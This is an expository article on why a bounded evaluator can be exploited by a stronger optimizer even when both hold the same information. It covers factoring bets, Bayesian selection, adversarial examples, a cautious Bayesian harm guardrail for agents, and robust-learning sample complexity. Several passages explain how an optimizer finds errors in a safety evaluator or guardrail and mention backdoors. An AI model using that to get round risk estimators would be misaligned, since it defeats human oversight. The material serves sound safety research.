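# Computational asymmetry between a bounded evaluator and a stronger optimizer

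## Why an evaluator can be fooled when it has all the information

Computational asymmetry exists when two parties hold the same information but one can work out more from it than the other. Here the two parties are an evaluator and an optimizer. An evaluator is any agent, model or procedure that assigns scores or probabilities to inputs or options, such as a spam filter that rates how legitimate each message looks. An optimizer is a process that searches for inputs or options the evaluator scores highly, like a spammer who rewords an advertisement until it gets through. The evaluator's score is a proxy for a true value, such as whether a person would want the message, and the two can differ.

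An evaluator can have all the information it needs to reach the right answer and still miss it because the computation takes too long. This case is harder than one where the evaluator has seen too little, which is also a frequent cause of error. A filter that has never encountered a certain kind of fraud will probably miss it, but more examples would help. Suppose instead that an optimizer has the same information as the evaluator and can compute far more. Can any Bayesian evaluator that runs in reasonable time anticipate what the optimizer will find?

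A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, its probabilities over hypotheses before seeing the data, and conditions on the data to get a posterior, its probabilities afterwards. For example, a doctor's estimate of the probability that a patient has a disease is a prior before the test result and a posterior after it.

### The factoring bet

Someone picks two odd primes, multiplies them and announces the product N, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Every odd prime leaves remainder 1 or 3, and the product leaves 1 only if both primes leave the same remainder (two primes that leave 3 work because 3 × 3 is 9, which leaves 1). Another person then bets on whether the smaller prime leaves 1 or 3. The correct answer is 1 for 8633, which is 89 × 97, and 3 for 6557, which is 79 × 83.

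Suppose one contract pays 1.00 if the remainder is 1, and another pays 1.00 if it is 3. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices at which it will buy or sell. On this reading, an evaluator that assigns probability 1/2 to each remainder will buy or sell either contract at 0.50.

Each pair of primes p and q is a hypothesis, under which the probability of seeing N is 1 if pq = N and 0 otherwise. A whole number factors into primes in only one way, so N determines the pair, and the ideal posterior probability of "remainder 1" is either 0 or 1. An evaluator that cannot factor N can write down this calculation but can't carry it out, so it assigns "remainder 1" a probability of 1/2.

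An optimizer that knows the factors can choose the winning side of every bet. It pays 0.50 and collects 1.00 each time, so it gains 50.00 over 100 bets. The evaluator's probabilities still look fine by the usual standard, because about half of all such numbers do have a smaller prime that leaves remainder 1. They are right on average over the numbers, but the evaluator loses on every contract because the optimizer picks the side.

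Whether 1/2 is the right average depends on how the announcer chooses N. Dummit, Granville and Kisilevsky (2014), in *Big biases amongst products of two primes*, counted the odd products of two primes up to ten million and found that pairs in which both primes leave remainder 3 occur about 16% more often than an even four-way split would give. Among the numbers that qualify for the bet, roughly 58% are therefore products of such pairs. An evaluator quoting 1/2 would lose money there to a rival who had only tallied past cases. Saad Eddin and Suzuki (2019), in *On the distribution of products of two primes*, collect and extend results showing that the bias fades quickly for large numbers if the larger prime is at most a fixed multiple of the smaller. So if the primes are large, random and of similar size, 1/2 is a fair average.

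### What it means for the bet to be hard

Small numbers are easy to factor. Trying primes in order finds the factor 89 of 8633 on the twenty-fourth attempt, and it is quicker to notice that 8633 is 93² − 4², which equals (93 − 4)(93 + 4). Neither method is practical for the product of two random primes of several hundred digits.

Computer scientists call a procedure efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, such as the number of digits n. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the standard contrast between multiplying and factoring. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. The fastest known method for factoring an n-digit number on an ordinary computer takes about 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps, which outgrows every polynomial. In an example Aaronson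 borrows from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but far fewer can find the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large random primes is the classic candidate, though nobody has proved that factoring their product is hard. That factoring is hard is a hardness assumption, an unproved but widely tested claim that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem.

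Researchers are still testing how hard factoring is. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reported that an Anthropic researcher had used the company's Claude model and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit (270-digit) number. This took a lot of well-coordinated hardware but no new algorithm, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). AI agents at Google DeepMind then made attacks on 1024-bit keys cheaper, though Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, described keys of 2048 bits and more as still secure. A large enough quantum computer could factor efficiently, but nobody has built one, and the late-November rumours of a fast method for ordinary machines were unconfirmed. Then on 5 December Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI,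 disclosed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics under some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The claim that factoring is hard therefore depends on what people know at a given date, but the general argument requires only that some one-way function exists.

The bet also has a subtler gap, because it depends on only one fact about the primes, which might be easier to learn than the primes themselves. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) avoids this problem by using a one-way function f that rearranges the strings of n bits, so that each string X has a unique scrambled version f(X). The evaluator sees f(X) and a random string r, and bets on whether the bits of X at the positions marked in r add up to an even or an odd number. X and f(X) carry the same n bits of information, and either can be computed from the other given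 unlimited computation. But Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that any efficient method for beating even odds here by a non-negligible margin would yield an efficient method for inverting f. So if f is one-way, no efficient evaluator can do noticeably better than 1/2. The factoring bet works the same way and can be checked by hand, but its guarantee is slightly weaker.

### Having information and being able to use it

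In what sense does the evaluator "have" the answer? Claude Shannon's measure of information ignores the cost of computing, so by that measure N carries one full bit about the remainder, which is all there is to know. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace it with a measure relative to a set V of prediction rules that an observer can actually run. Let Y be the thing to predict and X the evidence. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the smallest average surprise that any rule in V achieves,

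$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right],$$

and the usable information is the drop in uncertainty that the evidence brings:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X).$$

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's quantity, and N provides one bit. If V contains only efficient rules and the bet is as hard as it looks, N provides almost no usable information. Processing can increase usable information, although it can't increase Shannon's quantity. In the second case, factoring N raises the usable information from about zero to one bit without any new observations.

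Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast a coin toss one has not seen with the 87,653rd digit of π, which one can work out by thinking, without observing anything. Standard probability theory allows doubt about the coin but not about the digit. If the digit is in fact a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this by 1950. It matters for betting because the classic defence of Bayesian reasoning is that nobody can construct a Dutch book against it, meaning a set of bets that loses for certain. This defence holds only for reasoners who know every consequence of their beliefs. Anyone who has worked out more of those consequences than the reasoner can construct the Dutch book, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, and the optimizer with the factors is doing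 this.

### More data, a secret, or more computation

An optimizer's advantage can come from different sources, and the remedy depends on the source. The rival with the tally of old cases, who knew about the 58%, had an advantage in data. The evaluator can catch up by collecting the same tally.

Someone who multiplies large primes together knows the factors of the product without having to factor it. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a hypothetical security whose contract contains a 1000-digit number and which pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded, matches the last digit of one of the number's factors. An unsophisticated seller can write such a contract and estimate its worth, but even the best-equipped bank could not price it. In the paper's main example, which is closer to real finance,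 a seller knows which of its asset classes are worthless "lemons" and packs too many of them into some of its pooled products. A buyer with unlimited computation could detect this without knowing which classes are bad, by checking every possible group of classes for suspicious clustering. A real buyer cannot run that check if, as computer scientists believe, the underlying search problem is intractable. This kind of secret therefore gives the seller an advantage only over a bounded evaluator, unlike the face of a coin hidden under a cup, which no amount of computation can reveal.

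An optimizer with an edge in computation alone receives N when everyone else does, with no hint, and factors it. This is the pure form of the central question, and it is narrower than the cryptographic examples suggest, because the problem has to be beyond the evaluator's reach but within the optimizer's. A 270-digit N now qualifies if the evaluator has a laptop and the optimizer has a large stock of graphics processors. According to the public record up to September 2026, no ordinary computer could factor a 617-digit N (2048 bits), so a bettor who won on one most likely had a secret. The evaluator loses 50.00 in both cases, but only the second requires someone to have planted the number.

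If neither side can factor N, the price of 1/2 does no harm. Similarly, *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) counts an attack only if an efficient adversary can carry it out. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, showed that hardness can also protect the evaluator. They constructed a task in which every input carries a digital signature, and an attacker who wants to alter the input must forge a new one. An attacker with unlimited computation can do so by exhaustive search, but an efficient one would have to break standard cryptography.

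An evaluator that suspects a stronger opponent may also decline to trade, or treat the opponent's eagerness for one side as a sign of which side wins. This works in the factoring bet. In markets it has a cost, which Arora and colleagues measure as the gap between what buyers will pay and what sellers think the product is worth. Many evaluators can't decline, because they must choose one of the options they are given and so have to rank them somehow.

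### Four explanations for adversarial inputs

The same question came up in machine learning over image classifiers. An adversarial input is one chosen so that the evaluator or classifier errs on it, such as a photograph with changes too faint for a person to notice that nonetheless gets a wrong label. Write f for the true labelling, h for the classifier and ε for the largest change allowed. The quantity to keep small is then

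$$\Pr_{X}\left[\exists z : \lVert z\rVert \le \varepsilon \text{ and } h(X+z) \ne f(X+z)\right],$$

the chance that a random input has some misclassified neighbour. A robust classifier keeps it small. In 2018 every known method failed to, and Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, set out four possible reasons:

1. No robust classifier exists.
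2. One exists, but finding it takes too much data.
3. The available data are enough to identify one, but the computation is intractable.
4. A workable algorithm exists and nobody has found it yet.

Some theoretical models of images imply that robustness is impossible, but people recognise pictures robustly and with few errors, which is evidence against impossibility for that task at least. The argument that robustness fails for lack of data rests on examples such as telling apart two bell-shaped clusters of points in d dimensions, where ordinary accuracy needs only one sample and robustness needs on the order of √d. That is more data, but hardly a prohibitive amount. Work on defences generally assumes that a better algorithm exists. Bubeck and colleagues argued against the data explanation and proved that computational intractability is a real possibility.

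Most answers to the central question take a position on the items in this list. People who think an ideal Bayesian evaluator would not be fooled assume that the data are sufficient. If they also expect practical systems to come close to that ideal, they are relying on an algorithm that nobody has found yet. The view that the evaluator lacks enough computation depends on intractability, as does the work on backdoors, which are hidden properties that someone plants in a model to produce adversarial inputs at will.

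Three further proposals have more limited goals, because the full problem may be intractable. The first is to build an evaluator that passes a stated class of tests. The second is to have the stronger system supply an argument that the weaker one can check, much as an optimizer could supply the factors 89 and 97 for the evaluator to multiply. The third is to make bad inputs harmless without finding them. If robust classifiers did not exist for the tasks people care about, extra computation would not protect the evaluator, and even the ideal Bayesian would still make mistakes that an optimizer could find.

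## The view that an ideal Bayesian evaluator would not be fooled

An evaluator with unlimited computation would lose nothing on the factoring bet, because it would know the factors too. More generally, the strongest form of the Bayesian view holds that if an evaluator's scores are exact posterior expectations, no amount of searching will find options that are worse, on average, than their scores.

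### Why picking the best option disappoints

This claim is surprising because searching for high scores usually leads to disappointment, even when nobody is cheating. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied an executive who picks the investment with the highest estimated value. Each estimate may be right on average, but the highest one is probably highest partly because its error was positive. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* repeats a textbook example in which every option is really worth 0 and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average gap between the highest estimate and the true value grows with the number of options, from about 0.85 with three to about 2 with thirty.

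Smith and Winkler's remedy is to put a prior on the true values, combine it with the estimates by Bayes' rule, and rank the options by their posterior means. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with a simulation of ten drugs. Their true effects follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each measurement adds noise with variance 4, so the posterior mean of a drug's effect is one fifth of its measurement. Senn picked a drug at random in 500 runs and the drug with the highest measurement in another 500. For each extra unit of measured effect, the true effect rose by 0.19 in the first group and 0.20 in the second, so selection made no real difference to the true effect one should expect from a given measurement.

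The highest of ten such measurements is about 3.44 on average. Someone who takes it at face value expects 3.44 but gets 0.69 on average, while an evaluator that reports the posterior mean correctly expects 0.69.

### Why the optimizer's computing power drops out

Let V(a) be the true value of option a, and let D be the data that both parties hold. The evaluator's score is the posterior mean, s(a) = E[V(a) | D]. The optimizer picks an option A = g(D, R), where g is any rule at all and R is randomness that carries no information about the true values once D is known, such as a series of coin flips. Given D and R, A is one particular option. Since R adds nothing to what D shows about its value,

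$$\mathbb{E}[V(A) \mid D, R] = s(A).$$

Averaging over D and R gives E[V(A)] = E[s(A)], so there is no expected disappointment. The equation holds however long the rule g takes to run, and even if the optimizer is hostile and looks for the option that will disappoint the evaluator most. Senn recounts that the statistician Philip Dawid made the same point in 1994, arguing that a posterior already accounts for all the data, so it doesn't matter whether someone chose the quantity of interest before or after looking at the data.

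The derivation assumes the optimizer has no extra information. If it has seen the coin under the cup, even an ideal evaluator can lose to it. The expectation is also an average over the evaluator's prior, so the guarantee may not hold for a particular true value. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian selective inference*, simulated an analyst who takes two noisy measurements of a quantity and reports a result only if the first is high. Ordinary Bayesian 90% intervals contained the truth 90% of the time when the quantity was drawn afresh from the prior. They contained it much less often when the quantity was fixed at a low value, where a high first measurement is mostly luck. Rasines and Young concluded that Bayesians should adjust for selection when the bias is large. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, also questioned the conventional view that no adjustment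 is needed.

Small choices in the prior can greatly change the posterior mean, even when the priors agree about any single drug taken alone. In one of Senn's examples, the best drug measures 3, the others average 1, and the noise variance is one half. If the drugs' true effects are independent, the posterior mean for the best one is 2, however many others there are. If the drugs belong to one chemical class and all share the same true effect, the posterior mean with 100 drugs is about 1.01.

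### What changes when the evaluator approximates

Suppose the evaluator can't compute s(a) and reports an approximation q(a), with error e(a) = q(a) − s(a). The optimizer still works from D and R, so the derivation now gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V(A) \mid D, R] = q(A) - e(A).$$

The expected disappointment is e(A), the evaluator's error on the option that the optimizer chose. It can be large even if the evaluator is almost always right. Suppose the evaluator scores a million options correctly except for one, which it overrates by 1 and ranks first. Its average error is one millionth. An optimizer that tries a hundred options at random will almost certainly miss the overrated one, but an optimizer that searches all million will always choose it.

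An evaluator is much safer if its error is at most ε on every option. The actual value of the optimizer's top-scoring choice then falls short of the evaluator's score by at most ε on average, and its ideal score is at most 2ε below that of the best option. But this requires accuracy on every option the optimizer can reach, including those nobody would find by chance.

The failure also shows in what the evaluator would learn from being told the optimizer's choice. An ideal evaluator would learn nothing about the true values, because it could already work out the choice from D, apart from the coin flips. A bounded evaluator can learn a lot, as in the factoring bet, where the side the optimizer takes reveals the remainder that the evaluator could not compute from N.

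A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates with the same problem. The objection holds for approximate posterior means but not for exact ones. The essay defines an option's "true" expected value as the figure one would calculate with unlimited time, money and computation, so some of the executive's error comes from computing too little.

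### Doubts about the prior and about the update

Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, accepted this reasoning but doubted that any real system meets its assumptions. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide to a goal once people optimize for it. Demski considered an agent that is unsure which utility function (assignment of values to outcomes) is the true one, and that maximizes the average over the candidates. He granted that this is the best possible strategy, and that Goodhart's law causes no problem, if the true function is drawn from the agent's distribution and the distribution covers everything that counts as evidence. But he withdrew even his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning solves the simple kind of Goodhart problem that the optimizer's curse describes.

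Demski's main doubt is about the prior. Bayesian guarantees usually assume realizability, meaning that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right. He thinks this assumption is unrealistic because the agent is a small part of the world it is trying to model. Without realizability, an agent can repeatedly find that its estimates were too high, update each time, and still overestimate.

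A broad prior may not be good enough even if it gives the true utility function a reasonable weight. Demski argued that the weight only sets the rate at which the agent trades one candidate off against another. Suppose the true function has weight 0.4 and the other candidates share the remaining 0.6. An option worth 0 on the true function and 1 on all the others averages 0.6, so it beats an option worth 1 on the true function and 0 on the others, which averages 0.4. In the worst case, only a weight above one half guarantees that the true function affects the choice.

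This example is compatible with the derivation. If the weights are right, the agent expects 0.6 and gets 0.6 on average, with 0 in 40% of cases. The guarantee allows terrible outcomes as long as the agent's expected value accounts for them. Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticizing, agreed that realizability is needed but thought the one-half threshold too pessimistic. The threshold depends on value being roughly linear in resources. If losing some key ingredient is a disaster under the true function, so that the first option is worth −10 rather than 0, the average falls to −3.4 and the agent avoids the option. Demski agreed that extra assumptions of some kind could help.

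A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, added the reservation about computation in its *AISC team report* (2023). The team derived the no-disappointment result for an agent whose "ideal" belief distribution comes from exact updating on a well-specified prior. It also worked through cases where such an agent would distrust very high scores. In one case, the true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the noise in the proxy varies randomly from option to option. Past a certain point, a higher proxy value predicts a lower true value, because it probably comes from a very noisy option.

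The team thought a real agent could not have the ideal distribution, because the prior is notoriously difficult to specify and the update may be intractable to compute. The agent would have to maximize expected value under an estimated distribution instead. It would then still be optimizing a proxy for the right objective, a problem the team called a second-level Goodhart's law. Modelling the errors in the estimate would only create a third level. The team hoped Bayesian reasoning would still leave a smaller gap than the raw proxy does, but did not prove a bound.

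These reservations call for different remedies. A bad prior would also mislead an evaluator with unlimited computation, and better evidence or modelling might correct the prior. An optimizer with the same data and prior but a faster computer gains an advantage only from the difficulty of updating.

### Neural networks that can answer "don't know"

In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) worked out what an ideal Bayesian evaluator would look like for image classification. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many settings of its weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability, instead of using a single setting as an ordinary network does. These predictions agree near the training data and tend to disagree far from it, so the average becomes less certain there.

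Gal and Smith assume a network that fits its training data perfectly, and they prove that it has no adversarial examples under two conditions:

1. The network is built to ignore every change that leaves the correct label alone, such as shifting a picture sideways. Each training image then stands in for all of its harmless variants.
2. Its uncertainty rises above a set threshold everywhere outside small neighbourhoods of the training images and their variants.

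The proof has two cases. If an input is inside one of the neighbourhoods, the network gives it the label of the training image at the centre. If an input is outside all of them, the network gives an unconfident answer, and Gal and Smith count an input as adversarial only if the network is confident about it.

The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, since being uncertain in all the right places is most of what robustness requires. Gal and Smith acknowledged that they had not shown that any such network exists. The first condition also matters, because without it a network could be safe but nearly useless. In their example, the task is to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. A Bayesian network without built-in rotation invariance would be uncertain almost everywhere except at its training points. A network whose output doesn't change under rotation needs only one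 training point from each sphere.

Their experiments used small images of handwritten digits. They approximated the ideal with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples weight settings very accurately but is too slow for large networks. They then compared the attack that had won a 2017 competition with random noise of the same size.

| Network | Largest change allowed | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise |
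|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ideal Bayesian | 0.1 | 14% | 10% |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52% | 3% |
| Near-ideal Bayesian | 0.2 | 32% | 23% |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97% | 3% |

The attack was only slightly more effective than noise against the near-ideal network, whose confidence also fell as the images changed. Dropout, an approximation that needs little computation and switches off parts of the network at random, did worse. It left "holes", regions far from any training image where the network was confident. Gal and Smith found them by searching a grid for confident answers, and produced meaningless images that the network classified as digits. Averaging several dropout networks closed some of the holes. At a change of 0.1, it cut the competition attack's success from 37% to 26%. These were small networks, and the results show only that one attack failed against one good approximation. But they fit the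 derivation, since the errors appeared where the approximation was poor and a search could find them.

### A cautious bound on harm

An evaluator that averages over hypotheses can underestimate the risk of a disaster that only the correct hypothesis predicts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a guardrail that uses the highest estimate of harm from any plausible hypothesis. If it considered every hypothesis, and one of them was correct, it would never underestimate the risk, but it might forbid almost everything. To avoid this, it considers only hypotheses that remain plausible given the data.

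The setting is a countable list of theories, one of which, τ\*, is true and has a prior probability above zero. Each theory assigns a probability of harm to each action. In the simpler case, the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the posterior eventually concentrates on τ\*. Let τ̃ be the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Once τ\* has the highest posterior, τ̃ must predict at least as much harm as τ\*, because otherwise τ\* would have the larger product. The theorem guarantees that τ\* will eventually have the highest posterior, but it doesn't give a limit on how many observations this takes.

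An agent's observations depend on its own earlier actions, so the second case drops the assumption of independence. The posterior on the truth may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to collapse. For any δ, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that it never falls below δ times its prior, P(τ\*). The guardrail goes through the theories from most to least probable, and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, itself included. Call the set it keeps at time t M(t). If α is smaller than δP(τ\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time t and for every action x,

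$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in M(t)} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau).$$

Because the bound covers every action at once, it still holds for whichever action a stronger optimizer finds through a long search. It also holds for the true theory, whereas the no-disappointment result holds on average over the prior.

The bound depends on the prior weight of the true theory. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below about 0.00005, so the guardrail must consider some very improbable theories. If the true theory has no prior weight, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and an observer who believes it is biased, either towards heads or equally strongly towards tails. The observer swings forever between being nearly certain of a heads bias and nearly certain of a tails bias.

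The guardrails were tested on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten hidden binary digits determine the average payout of each arm, so there are 1,024 possible theories of the payouts. The agent plays for up to 25 turns, learning as it plays, and favours arms with high expected payouts. A payout above a threshold makes the machine explode and ends the episode, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. Each guardrail estimates the probability that an arm will cause an explosion, and blocks the arm if the estimate exceeds a cutoff.

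Over 10,000 episodes per setting, a "cheating" guardrail that was given the true theory had almost no explosions at strict cutoffs. It had many at a cutoff of 0.1, as expected, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns adds up to a 93% chance of an explosion. A guardrail that used the plain posterior average had no explosions at strict cutoffs and frequent ones at looser cutoffs, generally with lower rewards than the cheating guardrail. The cautious guardrail's performance depended heavily on α. It blocked almost every arm when α was near 0, so the agent was safe but earned little, and it blocked so few when α was near 1 that explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

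These results are less encouraging than the theorem. The theorem guarantees that the cautious estimate is high enough with probability at least 1 − α/P(τ\*), which here is 1 − 1,024α. This bound reaches zero when α is about 0.001, so the theorem guaranteed nothing at the settings that let the agent earn much. At large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of arms whose true risk was 50%. The experiment also did not include a stronger optimizer. A computer can update 1,024 theories exactly, and the agent chose arms for their payouts without looking for mistakes in the guardrail.

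Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds can in principle be estimated with enough computation, and they list the practical obstacles as open problems. They suggest training a neural network to estimate the posterior, and cite work on causal structures and language models as a sign that this is feasible. They write that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. Finding the theory in that set that predicts the highest risk of harm also means solving another optimization problem each time the agent acts. A complete theory of the data may also be too large to handle. Finally, a neural network that estimates risk could have adversarial inputs, so they ask how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the estimator.

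## The view that computation, not data, is what runs short

A neural network that estimates risk can have loopholes because it had too few training examples, or because it had enough examples but nobody could compute a better network from them in reasonable time. The failures look the same from outside, but researchers have separated the two causes on artificial tasks, where they can calculate how many examples a learner needs and how long it must run.

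### A task where robustness takes more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, made the best-known case that data is what runs short. Their task has two classes of points in d dimensions, each a round, bell-shaped cloud, with one centred on a point θ and the other on −θ. The coordinates of θ are about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). In high dimensions the noise is much larger than the signal, so any single coordinate is weak evidence of the class.

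One labelled example is still enough for ordinary learning. The learner multiplies the example by its label, +1 or −1, to get a list of weights w, and classifies a new point x by the sign of the weighted sum w·x. Across all the coordinates, the weak evidence adds up to about d and the noise to a small fraction of d, so the classifier errs on at most 1% of new points.

Now suppose an attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε. By pushing each one in the harmful direction, the attacker moves the weighted sum by ε times the total size of the weights. After one example the weights are mostly noise, each about d^(1/4) in size, so the attack moves the sum by about ε·d·d^(1/4). That exceeds the signal once ε is larger than about d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, and the learner can withstand the attack once n is on the order of

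$$\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

For a fixed ε, a task with a hundred times as many dimensions needs ten times as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other method does much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm, however long it runs, has an average robust error of about one half, which is no better than giving every point the same label.

The gap depends on the kind of data, though. In a second task, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a learner that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. Most pixels in handwritten digits are also nearly black or nearly white, and adding a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the data it needed.

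Attacks were harder to resist on small colour photographs. The best network of 2018 resisted them on almost all of its training images but on only 47% of new ones, although it correctly classified about 87% of unaltered new images. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the dataset might be too small to train a robust network.

### How many examples single out a robust classifier

Bubeck and colleagues replied that if a robust classifier exists, identifying it usually takes a modest amount of data. Suppose a learner has a list of candidate classifiers, at least one of them perfectly robust. It tests every candidate against every allowed change to every training example, and keeps one that never fails. A candidate that fails on more than 1% of inputs passes the test on n random examples with probability at most 0.99ⁿ. With 2¹⁰⁰ candidates (about 10³⁰) and 7,500 examples, the chance that any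 such candidate passes is at most about 0.2%. Doubling the list requires only about 69 more examples to keep the same bound.

The number of examples therefore grows with the logarithm of N. If the best candidate has robust error δ and the learner will settle for δ + δ′, it needs on the order of

$$\frac{\delta+\delta'}{\delta'^2}\,\log N$$

examples. The argument extends to infinite families, because one candidate can stand in for all those that behave almost the same way. If each class of data comes from a generative neural network with a given number of weights and layers, the examples needed grow roughly with the product of the two. The two-cloud task of Schmidt and colleagues has about 2^d possible versions, so this general recipe needs on the order of d examples. That is more than the √d the task really takes, but still far from prohibitive.

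The recipe would take far too long to run. A computer that tested a billion candidates per second would need more than 30 trillion years to get through 10³⁰ of them. Testing even one candidate requires searching all the allowed changes to each example for one that causes a mistake.

### Voting over every subset of the data

The bound of Bubeck and colleagues does not settle how robust learning compares with ordinary learning in general. Researchers usually measure how much data ordinary learning takes by the VC dimension of a class of classifiers, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is v and some classifier in the class is perfect, a learner can reach error ε with on the order of v/ε examples, whatever distribution the data come from. Before 2026, the best bound on the number of examples for robust learning could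 grow exponentially with v.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) closed this gap in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* by proving that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Their result holds for any rule about which changes the attacker may make, and they also proved a version for cases where no classifier in the class is perfect. Montasser (2026) independently reached the same bound slightly earlier, in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, for the case where a perfect robust classifier exists.

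The obvious way to learn robustly is to choose the classifier in the class that makes the fewest robust errors on the training data. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked versions of its examples, is a practical approximation to this. But it can fail. For some classes with a VC dimension of only 1, no method that outputs a single member of the class learns robustly, however many examples it has. Hanneke and Shaeiri's method, binomial bagging, combines many classifiers instead:

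1. Form every subset of the m training examples, of which there are 2ᵐ.
2. For each subset, find a classifier in the class with the fewest robust errors on it.
3. Label each new input by majority vote.

The proof counts mistakes on left-out examples and assumes that some classifier in the class is perfectly robust on all m examples. Call an example hard if the vote, run without it, misclassifies some allowed change of it. Let q be the number of hard examples, and fix one such misclassified version of each. Every classifier trained with a hard example gets its changed version right, but at least half of those trained without it get that version wrong. These make up at least a quarter of all 2ᵐ classifiers. The classifiers therefore average at least q/4 errors on the q changed versions, so at least a sixteenth of them make q/5 errors or more.

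A class of VC dimension v can produce at most about (eq/v)ᵛ different error patterns on q points when q is larger than v. Many subsets must therefore lead to the same pattern, with at least q/5 errors. A classifier errs only on examples missing from its subset, so all these subsets leave out the same q/5 examples. Only a fraction 2^(−q/5) of all subsets do that. Since 2^(q/5) soon exceeds (eq/v)ᵛ as q grows, q can be at most 60v. A new input is in the same position as a left-out example, so the expected robust error is at most about 60v/m. With a VC dimension of 10 and 60,000 examples, this bound is 1%.

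With 60,000 examples, the number of subsets has more than 18,000 digits. A random sample of the subsets gives nearly the same vote, but it may also have to be very large, depending on the dual VC dimension. This can be as high as 2^(v+1) − 1, which is 2,047 if v is 10 and about 2 quadrillion if v is 50. Montasser proved that for some classes, any method that works by requesting the best robust classifier for one dataset after another must make at least as many requests as the dual VC dimension, even with extra examples.

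For many familiar classes, such as linear classifiers, the dual VC dimension is at most v or a fixed power of v. The remaining obstacle is then finding the classifier with the fewest robust errors, which can be intractable. Montasser's method is efficient only when that step is.

### Why the two findings agree

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning takes more data than ordinary learning on one kind of distribution, the two clouds. Hanneke and Shaeiri compared the guarantees that hold for every distribution and found them equal for the two kinds of learning. Both results can be true because ordinary learning needs unusually few examples on the two clouds. Linear classifiers through the origin in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d, so a guarantee for all distributions requires on the order of d examples for either kind of learning. On the two clouds, ordinary learning takes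 one example and robust learning takes about √d, both well below d.

A real need for more data can also come from too little computation. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, constructed an ordinary learning task that shows this. Each version of the task hides the solution to a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables. A useful example reveals the puzzle itself and one bit of an encoded copy of the solution. A learner with unlimited time can solve the puzzle after seeing it once, and then needs no more examples. A fast learner can't solve the puzzle, but it can decode the solution after seeing on the order of n examples.

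If such puzzles take exponential time to solve, even for algorithms that make random choices, then a learner with only a small fraction of n examples also needs exponential time. So a network may become more robust with more data because the extra examples reduce the computation needed to learn, even if the original data already contained the necessary information.

### A pattern that averages cannot find

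In the puzzle task, enough data makes up for slow computation, but Bubeck and colleagues designed a task where even very precise knowledge of the data is not enough. Nobody knows how to prove outright that every efficient algorithm fails on such a task, so they proved it for a large family of algorithms, using Michael Kearns's statistical query model. A learner in this model chooses a function of an example and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over the whole distribution, correct to within a tolerance τ. The average might measure how often the third coordinate is positive in one of the classes. The learner never receives individual examples. Logistic regression and gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, can work from such averages.

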